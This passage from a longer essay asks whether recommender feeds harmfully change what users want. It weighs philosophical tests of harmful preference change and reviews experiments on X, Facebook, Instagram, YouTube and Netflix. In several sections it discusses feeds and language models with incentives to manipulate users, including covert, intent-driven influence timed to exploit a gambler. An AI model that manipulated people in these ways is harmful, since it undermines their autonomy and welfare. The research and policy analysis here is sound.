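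A risk scheme could include direct questions about the longest-running measure in the training objective, whether the company retrains the system on data produced by its own choices, and how the company chooses between versions. A company knows most of this before launch, so even an early assessment like Canada's could include these questions.

The answers wouldn't be enough to assign a tier. A long horizon may remove clickbait, so it shouldn't automatically count against a system. A system may also never act on an incentive to change people, and one without that incentive can still change them by accident, as Krueger and colleagues point out. But a feed that retrains on its own results and maximises use over several months has an incentive to change people that a feed trained only on the next click may lack. An assessor could reasonably require the company running the first feed to track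 what happens to its users before asking the same of the company running the second.

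## When a change in what someone wants is a harm

A feed could have an incentive to change what Ruth wants, and act on that incentive, without harming her. Teachers, friends and therapists regularly change what people want, often on purpose, and people pay teachers and therapists to do it. Premise 4 is that some changes are harms even if the changed person doesn't complain, so it requires a way to distinguish those changes from the ones a good teacher makes.

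Ruth's case is in dispute, but two clearer cases can help to test possible answers. Omar takes up the cello because he wants to play film music. His teacher sets him Bach every week, and after two years he would rather play Bach than film music. Frank downloads a betting app for its free spins. A year later he would rather bet than do almost anything else, even on a quiet morning with his phone in another room. He has lost his savings, lied to his wife about it, and now wishes he had never seen the app. A good test should show that Omar's teacher did him no harm and that Frank is worse off.

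### Asking people afterwards

The simplest test is whether people approve of the change afterward. Omar and Ruth do, but Frank doesn't, so only Frank's change would count as a harm.

The social theorist Jon Elster explains in *Sour grapes* (2016) why approval can mislead. In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from him would not harm him. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for withholding them. Elster calls preferences "adaptive" when people unknowingly fit them to their options. Von Weizsäcker uses the word differently, for tastes that still favour a move after the person has got used to it. Elster also argues that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so satisfaction could not guide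 the choice between policies.

Ruth's situation differs from the fox's because the choir is still there and has asked her back. But like him, she approves of a process that helped produce her approval. Approval is therefore least reliable where influence is strongest. Ruth might have regrets if a feed changed half of her tastes, but she would be content if it changed all of them.

Frank is the best counterexample. In month ten he is certain that a big win is close, resents his wife's questions and would say in any survey that he loves the app. He already owes most of what he will owe in month twelve. Judged by his approval, however, the app is harmless in month ten and becomes harmful only in month twelve.

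We shouldn't ignore approval altogether, since Omar's love of Bach is also a product of the lessons he is grateful for. Fitting what happened to be available isn't a fault in a preference either. Omar learned the cello because a cellist lived on his street, and he might have loved the sitar just as much. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that adaptation is the wrong thing to worry about. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but traces the problem to covert influence. Colburn's explanation fits these cases better, because Omar knows roughly how he came to love Bach, while Ruth doesn't know how she came to prefer her phone.

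### Agreeing in advance

If approval afterwards comes too late, one could check whether the person consented beforehand. Omar asked for lessons and expected his teacher to influence his taste. Ruth agreed to watch some videos and Frank agreed to try some free spins, but neither agreed to become a different sort of person.

But a lack of consent can't be enough to make a change harmful. Nobody asks a small child whether she would like to become someone who loves reading, and few people agree in advance to how a friendship will change them. Even Omar's consent was not fully informed. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit points out that a person facing a transforming choice can judge it only by present beliefs and desires, without knowing what the new ones will be like. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, she doubts that the usual theory of rational choice applies to such decisions at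 all.

Ruth's defenders could reply that she consented a little at a time, since she opened the app every evening and could have closed it after any video. But it is hard to say whether those small agreements add up to agreeing to the whole change.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it back down. Every turn looks like a good deal, because he feels no worse and is $10,000 richer. After a thousand turns, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would return all the money to be rid of the device.

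If "<" means that he likes the setting on the right better, his preferences go round in a circle:

0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0

Von Weizsäcker's method of ranking lives by chains of improvements doesn't work here because it requires that there be no such circles. Quinn thought that most people resemble this man in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives his everyday example, in which one more bite brings pleasure and no visible weight gain, but a great many bites together cause visible weight gain.

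White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, compares explanations of where the man goes wrong. Several philosophers say that he should choose a stopping point at the start, such as 300, and keep to it. White objects that a man who went all the way to 1,000 without ever making a plan has broken no plan but has clearly made a mistake. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think the mistake lies in the series of turns as a whole. The man's goal of a life without too much pain is vague, so no particular turn of the dial ruins it, and each turn can be reasonable even though taking all of them is not. White finds this incomplete too, and would judge each turn by the plan it would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not the man made one.

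On all of these accounts, a thousand sensible and informed agreements don't amount to sensible agreement to the result. An inspector who judged each turn as a separate offer would rightly approve every one, and the man would still end up in agony. White's proposal also suggests asking users of a feed what limit they would have set at the start. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set one when given the chance.

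The man's tastes never change, so he regrets the total by the same standard he used at each step. Ruth has no regrets, which makes her case harder. They also differ in what they can find out before choosing. Before each turn, the man may try every setting on the dial, including 1,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting. Ruth can delete the app on any evening, but in January she had no way to try out being someone who would rather watch than sing.

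### Drifting

Ullmann-Margalit calls it drifting when a person makes a large change through a series of small decisions, without realising that any of them is big. People can see only in retrospect that these decisions settled the shape of a life. She cites observations that some people drift into careers, marriages and even crime, and adds drug addiction as another example.

Someone who knowingly makes a big decision often remembers the life they rejected and may judge their current one against it. Ruth never decided against the choir. She was too tired to go one Tuesday and too busy the next, so she has no rejected life to compare with the one she has. How she spends her evenings matters less than whom she marries, but she could still have lost a good deal this way without ever deciding to give it up.

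Small steps can also improve consent. Ullmann-Margalit recommends them when people can manage them, such as a couple who live together before deciding whether to marry, or an academic who teaches abroad for a term before taking a permanent post there. These people know what they are trying out and can go back. Ruth could also go back, but she didn't know she was trying anything out. Her agreement each night is good evidence that she wanted to watch that night, but only weakly suggests that she accepted the change in what she wanted.

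### What counts as manipulation

Omar's teacher and Frank's app also differ in method. The teacher explains why a phrase works, and Omar can disagree. If the app has learned to send Frank free spins whenever he is about to stop for the night, many people would call that manipulation.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that definitions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive to influence people isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a program acting at random could, by an unlikely chance, behave just as a manipulator would.

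As they use the word, a system has intent when its behaviour reflects some kind of planning towards an objective, whether or not the system is conscious. One way to look for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If Frank stopped responding to free spins and the app switched to flattering messages that worked just as well, that would be evidence of intent. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, but if the definition left it out, a system that did something harmful once while trying out actions at random would count as manipulative.

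Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence that people know about persuasion if people agree to it and coercion if they don't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, disagree and think a system can manipulate people who know what it is doing and how. Frank's case supports them. Suppose he reads an article about how betting apps time their offers, and goes on betting. He now knows about the influence and doesn't agree to it. But nobody has coerced him in the sense Carroll and colleagues adopt, which is leaving him only one acceptable choice. If a system can manipulate people openly, then a notice explaining how Ruth's feed works might not settle whether the feed manipulates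 her.

Harm is the hardest of the four to define. One approach is to compare the person with a baseline, but someone must still decide whether the difference is bad. Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn, even if a student had asked for its help.

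Premise 4 has a further problem. If influence counts as manipulation only when it is harmful, nobody can prove the harm by pointing to the manipulation.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google avoid this circle in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) by defining manipulation by its method. Manipulation, as they define it, deliberately bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, whereas rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine. They hold that manipulation always wrongs people to some extent, even if it fails, and call this wrong "process harm". Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or behaviour is bad for the person.

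In nine experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often an AI model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed what people believed or did. A regulator could therefore miss effective influence by counting only tactics, or miss failed attempts by looking only at results.

Each kind of harm can occur without the other. An app that tricked people into exercising would do process harm but might leave them healthier. Carroll and colleagues mention a milder case. Organ donor registrations rise greatly when people are registered unless they opt out, because changing a default takes effort. Someone could also become a compulsive gambler at a weekly poker game with honest friends. That person may end up as badly off as Frank even though nobody did anything dishonest, so judging a change by its method alone would miss the harm.

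Process harm is hard to locate in Ruth's feed because no single dog video gets around her reasoning. If anything does, it is the selection of videos. A series can be manipulative even when none of its parts is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes continual nagging among its examples, though a single reminder wouldn't count as nagging.

### Illegitimate value change

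In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, AI safety researcher Ammann calls a change in values illegitimate when something significantly impedes the person's ability to determine its direction and correct its course. A change can meet this definition even if no one tricked the person. Ammann criticizes today's recommender systems by this standard, because users take no meaningful part in the change and the feed's design makes it harder for them to correct.

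Ammann also expects such systems to simplify people's tastes, since predictable customers are more profitable. A digital assistant might improve its results by narrowing someone's taste in food to burgers and fries. A commenter on the post disputes this, arguing that clickbait can make people less predictable. The commenter adds that a wholly benevolent company would face the same problem, because it is difficult to specify which changes are legitimate.

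Whether Ruth's change was legitimate depends on what counts as being able to correct it. She can delete the app in seconds, but she no longer wants to. If losing the wish counts as losing the ability, then Omar, who no longer wants to play film music, has lost it too, and his teacher did something wrong. If it doesn't, almost any change an app causes is legitimate as long as the user can delete the app.

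It makes more sense to apply the test while the change is still going on. A year into his lessons, Omar knew that his teacher was steering him towards Bach, and he could have asked for something else. In June, Ruth may still have slightly preferred singing. She could have acted on that preference if she had known it was fading, but the app showed her only the next video.

### Preferences about preferences

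People also care about what they want. Frank enjoys betting but wishes he didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. They propose that recommender systems learn such "meta-preferences", or preferences about other preferences. Some of these concern the future. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a system that permanently kept mushrooms away from this person would do them a disservice. Others concern how a change comes about. Omar might welcome a teacher's influence on his taste but object to hypnosis, even if it gave him the same love of Bach.

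A system that had all this information and could predict its own effects could ask users, before showing them something, whether they were comfortable with how it might change them. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn people before they watch. Carroll and colleagues suggest a simpler version in which Meta would ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take account of the answer. Meta could also ask afterwards whether they approve of any change. Carroll and colleagues warn that some of users' wishes conflict with the company's interests.

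This proposal is attractive because the standard comes from the person and at least partly predates the change. But Ruth may have had no opinion in January about whether she wanted to become fonder of videos. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their other preferences with permission. They believe meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't know how hard it would be to shift them.

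Meta-preferences can also change for innocent reasons. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) describes a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become a bore like his friends who had. He eventually had a child, became as boring as he had feared, and was happy about it. He had a clear view beforehand, but it would be odd to say that fatherhood harmed him by overriding it. Ruth's preferences in January are evidence about what is good for her, but they can't always override her later ones.

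### Judging the life directly

The remaining option is to judge someone's life by a standard that doesn't depend on what they now want, such as health, money, close relationships and the ability to stop when they need to. By this standard, Frank is doing badly in month ten, whatever he says. Omar has gained a skill. Ruth has lost her rehearsals and many of her calls to her sister, and gained some restful evenings.

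The best counterexample is a woman who enters a silent religious order after years of thought. She gives up her salary and most contact with her family, and she never regrets it. Her life looks worse on almost any such list, but few people who knew her would say she had been harmed.

The table shows how the three cases fare. It treats Frank as he is at the end of the year.

| Test | Ruth | Omar | Frank | Counterexample |
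|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the change beforehand | No | Mostly | No | A child who learns to love reading |
| Approves of it afterwards | Yes | Yes | No | Frank in month ten |
| It came about in an acceptable way | Unclear | Yes | No | A compulsion that began among honest friends |
| No worse off by an independent standard | Unclear | Yes | No | The woman in the silent order |

Each test gets some case wrong, so none can define a harmful change on its own. But they get different cases wrong, and someone who fails several tests is much more likely to have been harmed than someone who fails one. Even in month ten, when Frank approves of the change, he fails the other three tests.

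### Is this paternalism?

Ruth is an adult who can leave whenever she likes, and she says her evenings are good. A regulator who declares her worse off seems to be ranking choirs above dog videos. People used to worry about novels in much the same way. It is hard to see who would be a better judge of what Ruth enjoys than Ruth herself.

The best reply is that Ruth doesn't decide the matter by herself when the regulator leaves the feed alone. Her ranking changed between January and December, and the company's software helped determine which version a regulator would hear about. Respecting her judgement must include respecting the judgement she had before the feed changed it. A rule can do that without judging how she should spend her evenings. It could require the company to show her in June how her habits have changed, ask whether this is what she wants and make it easy to act on her answer.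 If she looks at the record and keeps watching, she has made a choice she wasn't offered before, and the regulator should leave her alone.

That reply would not justify stopping Ruth from watching, or making the feed so dull that she gives up. It supports modest duties to inform and ask, although frequent questions would annoy people who are happy with their apps. Those duties would not protect Frank in month ten, because he would look at the record and keep betting. To protect him, a regulator has to rely on a standard other than his current wishes. It can limit itself to losses that almost nobody disputes, such as the loss of his savings, and two months later Frank himself agrees about those.

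### How much of premise 4 survives

Premise 4 requires only that some changes be harms even when the person does not complain, and by month ten Frank's change is one of them. But his case does little to support the wider argument about risk tiers, because the EU's ban on manipulation could already cover an app that exploits a gambler's weaknesses until he has lost his savings. The tiers are more likely to miss Ruth's feed, but it is much less certain that the feed harmed her.

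A small change to her story would make the harm clearer. Suppose in December she still says that being close to her sister matters more to her than how she spends her evenings. But she now prefers her phone after dinner, and the weekly calls have dwindled to one every few months without her noticing. She is worse off by a standard she held in January and still holds, even though she has no complaint and no video misled her. We can say this without ranking singing above dog videos. An assessor would have to ask users what matters to them, and then find out whether they still have it, to discover this kind of harm.

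## What experiments on feeds have found

Researchers could test whether a feed could change other people as it changed Ruth by giving the app to randomly chosen choir singers, keeping it from others, and asking them all a year later how they would most like to spend an evening. Nobody appears to have run that experiment. The large experiments on feeds have mostly been about politics, and they measured attitudes, meaning how favourably people view a policy, politician or party. Someone can come to dislike a president without any change in what she wants from her own life. These experiments still bear on premises 2 and 3, because random assignment provides the baseline that viewing data lack.

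### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied American users of X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. X then offered two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The default "For you" feed used an algorithm to reorder those posts and add others from accounts the user didn't follow.

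The researchers recorded which feed each person already used, assigned everyone at random to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people answered a second survey. Roughly 85% of them said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

This produced two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed switched it off. The rest kept the feed they had. The table shows the differences between those who switched and those who stayed, in standard deviations.

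| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to policies and current events | 0.12 more conservative | No significant effect |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 higher | 0.06 lower, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Well-being | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one. The attitude index combines questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population past about 5% of other people. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents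 seem to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Participants also ranked policy areas by priority, the closest any of these feed experiments comes to measuring a preference. But a participant might rank inflation higher because she has read that prices are rising faster, which would be a change in belief.

### The accounts people followed

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed).

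People who switched the algorithm on started to follow some of the accounts it showed them. By the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Because of these new follows, if they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who never switched.

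Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching off the algorithm had no effect. Long-time users had already followed the accounts it promoted and kept following them, so much of that content stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was switched off.

If this is right, the lasting change may be in the user's account as well as in the user. Suppose a man's views on Ukraine stay the same after he switches the algorithm off. The views may be durable, or they may fade within days but be renewed by posts from accounts he followed while it was on. The second explanation doesn't require high retention, and he could undo the effect by unfollowing them.

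The mechanism also raises a doubt about premise 2. Following an activist takes one tap but might affect a user more than most of the thousands of posts he sees in seven weeks. A reviewer could in principle examine the few recommendations that led to such a choice. The experiment compared whole feeds, so it can't show how much each post contributed to the effect.

### Different people on each feed

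In the retention model, if two people have the same earlier shift and only one keeps getting the daily push, the gap between them depends only on the push, the retention and the number of days, not on how long they had used the algorithm before. For this experiment, the model predicts that switching off the algorithm would move people 0.12 in the liberal direction. The measured effect was 0.02 in the conservative direction and indistinguishable from zero.

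Followed accounts could explain the failed prediction, because they continue to influence users after the algorithm is off. Hysteresis is another possibility, if long-time users had reached a point where more exposure added little and less exposure took little away. Or the two groups may have been different kinds of people.

The groups differed before the experiment began. The 76% who started on the algorithmic feed had mostly kept or gone along with the default, while the other 24% had actively chosen the chronological feed. Those who chose it were older on average, were more likely to have a degree and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that reweighting can't rule out differences they didn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

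The effect of 0.12 comes from people who had deliberately avoided the algorithm. They may be unusually sensitive to it, or they may have reacted strongly because it was newer to them. The experiment never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people, which would have been a more direct test of whether the effect lasts.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the best evidence came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*,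 2023).

People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the change of feed had no significant effect on their political knowledge, polarisation or other main attitudes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users that also lasted three months. The researchers kept the algorithm but had it show fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. None of the eight measures of attitudes and beliefs changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

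Other parts of the project had similar results. In a third experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Princeton SPIA reports that these users knew less about the news afterwards, but their political attitudes didn't change. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

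These results conflict with the X experiment less than they seem to. Polarisation didn't change on X either, and switching off the algorithm had no effect on any of the three platforms. Nyhan and colleagues' null result probably isn't explained by a slight shift to the right among all users. Several of their measures concern how extreme people are or how loyal they are to their own side, so such a shift would make conservatives more extreme and liberals less so, and the average might not change. But the researchers also looked for different effects on liberals and conservatives and found none.

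### Meta's temporary changes

Facebook's algorithm changed while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ordinary feed, so their control condition changed partway through.

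Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped the experiment. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference.

Disclosure is also in dispute. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much, according to Courthouse News. Meta said it had been forthcoming. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence,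 according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

The criticism applies most strongly to the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, and less to the finding about attitudes. For part of the three months, Guess and colleagues were testing an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, and removing that version had no detectable effect on people's attitudes. The usual version might have had more influence, but the emergency changes are not evidence that it did.

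### What a null result can show

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, explain why taking something away is a poor test of the effects it has already had. Suppose researchers ask long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. Their fluency will hardly change, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. People may forget a language more slowly than they learned it, and the same could be true of opinions and tastes.

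In the retention model, with a daily retention of r, the gap between people with and without the algorithm reaches 1 − rⁿ of its long-run size after n days. The table gives the long-run effect implied by a gap of 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks.

| Daily retention | Share of the long-run gap reached by day 49 | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.12 |
| 0.98 | 63% | 0.19 |
| 0.995 | 22% | 0.55 |
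| 0.999 | 5% | 2.5 |

For people who switched X's algorithm on, the last column estimates where they would end up if the model held. For Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, it is roughly an upper limit on the long-run effect of the posts they removed. The true limits are slightly lower because they surveyed people six to thirteen weeks after the start. Their null result rules out all but a small effect if retention is 0.98, but it rules out almost nothing at 0.999, because an effect that takes years to build would also take years to fade.

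The null results therefore count against large effects that fade within weeks or months, but provide little evidence about slower ones. Nyhan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their design can't capture earlier use of Facebook or cumulative effects over years. But they found no evidence that the results differed by how long people had been on Facebook.

A short withdrawal can even suggest the opposite of the truth. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that long-term smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look good for people. People on a chronological feed also still see what their friends share, which an algorithm may have shown to those friends first. This makes the two groups more alike and tends to hide any effect.

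People who leave a platform lose both its algorithm and the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another experiment, people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook seemed to lower net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results fit the idea that followed accounts keep an algorithm's influence going, although people who leave a platform also lose everything else on it.

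### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can also change one kind of content and leave the rest of the feed alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. The extension could move any post that showed at least four.

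The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. After a three-day baseline, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added hostile posts that fitted their own politics for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling.

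The extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, or 76 in a week. If each had the same effect, one post lowered warmth by about 0.03 degrees, which no survey could detect. Premise 2 would predict an effect this small, but the average would be the same if five or six of the 76 posts had caused the whole drop.

Moving hostile posts down the feed had an effect here, unlike switching off the algorithm in 2023. The extension intercepted these posts whether or not the user followed the accounts that wrote them, so followed accounts couldn't keep filling the top of the feed with them. It moved down about 85 posts a day in one group and added only 11 in the other, yet the effects were similar in size. Adding a hostile post may therefore have a larger effect than moving one down, but both estimates are too uncertain to tell.

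When asked afterwards, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension on their experience of X, so, like Ruth, they could change slightly without knowing why.

The changes in mood didn't last as long. People who saw more hostile posts reported more anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but the effect was no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party one day after the changes to the feed ended, so the experiment can't show whether warmth returned to normal within a week.

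These posts were also openly hostile, and a language model could identify them individually, so a check on single outputs would have found the cause. That makes this case easier to detect than a shift caused by a year of dog videos.

### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a real video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, for up to five videos in total. Some people got two recommendations from each side of the issue, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched.

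The slanted menu changed what people watched. Compared with the balanced menu, it raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Attitudes to the policy hardly changed. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the choice and showed some people increasingly extreme videos, to test the theory that YouTube leads viewers down a "rabbit hole". These videos didn't produce substantial effects either.

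The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants took the final survey straight afterwards. The experiments are good tests of whether slanted recommendations quickly change people's minds, but they couldn't have detected a push as small as the one assumed for Ruth, which is 0.01 standard deviations a day. The first three experiments could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.02 to 0.04 on the attitude scale, which runs from 0 to 1. A standard deviation on that scale can't exceed 0.5, so a day's push would be at most 0.005.

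One result fits poorly with premise 2. Among people with moderate views, attitudes differed depending on whether the researchers started them on a liberal or a conservative video. The estimated effects of that first video were two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendation menu that the experiments could reliably detect. Part of this may have come from the videos people chose next. Even so, a single output can sometimes have a measurable effect, and it may matter more than the slant of everything recommended after it.

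### What users choose and what feeds push

By December, what Ruth watches depends on what the feed offers and on what she picks from it. Liu and colleagues measured both influences using political videos. Whether or not the feed was slanted, the share of videos that liberals and conservatives watched from their own side was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than if they had chosen at random. The slanted feed added to that by offering more videos from one side. If a feed offers Ruth more renovation videos, she will probably watch more of them even if her tastes stay the same.

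Audits that use bots isolate the algorithm's effect on what a feed shows. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots with histories ranging from far left to far right. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that TikTok showed its bots proportionally more Republican content. To check whether popularity explained the difference, the researchers compared what the bots saw with an estimate of what they would have seen if only likes, views and similar figures had determined the recommendations. Audits like these show what a feed promotes at a given time, but they can't show whether it changes what people want, because bots have no preferences.

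Studies of real users suggest that much of what people watch reflects interests they already had. Liu and colleagues describe research in which viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers already. In Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment, people who saw a third fewer like-minded posts became more likely to react to the ones that remained, so their taste for such posts evidently survived the cut. These studies don't show where the interests came from, since an algorithm may have introduced viewers to a channel years before they subscribed.

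In another study that Liu and colleagues describe, bots copied the viewing histories of real users who had watched extremist videos, then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier history. If Ruth's taste for renovation came only from a feed that kept offering it, a few weeks of watching something else might change what she saw.

### Films, celebrities and late nights

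The largest recent experiments outside politics measure what people watch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a Netflix experiment on eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of other titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) examines whether better recommendations narrow or widen the range of titles people watch, using changes to Netflix's recommender that reached 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025.

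To find a change in taste, Netflix would have to restore the usual mix and see whether people still went looking for unscripted shows.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) followed users after a change had ended. To reduce late-night use, a short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. The clips were promoted between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% relative to a randomly chosen control group. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

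Luo and colleagues think the week of videos changed the software's recommendations rather than the users' tastes. In their account, some people already liked celebrity videos, but the feed had rarely shown them any, so the software had no data on this. The campaign put some in their feeds, and the software recorded how they responded and kept recommending similar videos after the promotion ended.

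Their explanation fits the timing well, because use rose during the campaign itself, and a week of short clips is long enough for software to detect an existing taste but leaves little time for a new one to form. They also found that the mix of videos in people's feeds changed after the campaign, as their account predicts. But a new taste would have changed the feeds in much the same way, so a small change in what users wanted could have contributed to the rise in use.

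Estimates of retention that rely on behaviour can therefore overstate how long a change in tastes lasts. On X, a list of followed accounts can preserve an effect, and on this platform the recommender's own records apparently did. In both cases, a person's behaviour could stay changed for weeks even if the feed's original effect on her tastes had worn off within days. This may make little difference while she still uses the feed, but it would show when she left or the company reset her recommendations.

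### How far premises 2 and 3 have been tested

The table shows what the main experiments measured and when they stopped.

| Experiment | What it measured | Length of the change | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Attitudes, engagement, accounts followed | 7 weeks | At the end of the 7 weeks |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Attitudes, knowledge, behaviour | 3 months | During the 3 months |
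| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | Attitudes, beliefs, behaviour | 3 months | During the 3 months |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Feelings about the other party, emotions, engagement | 7 days | One day later |
| Liu and colleagues, imitation of YouTube | Attitudes, trust in media, viewing | 23 minutes on average | Straight afterwards |
| Luo and colleagues, short videos | Viewing | 1 week | Weeks later |

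Feeds clearly change what people do, often within days. There is also good evidence that they can slightly change some political attitudes over one to seven weeks, at least on X and among the people studied. These results are consistent with Premise 2, but none of the experiments shows that the effect came from many posts that each contributed a little.

The evidence for premise 3 is weaker. Only Luo and colleagues kept measuring for more than a day after the change ended, and they measured viewing, much as Allcott and colleagues measured phone use in *Digital Addiction*. No feed experiment seems to have measured how much of a change in people's attitudes remained months after the intervention stopped. None has tracked the same people for a year to see whether the effect keeps growing, and none has measured whether a feed changed how people rank ways to spend an evening.

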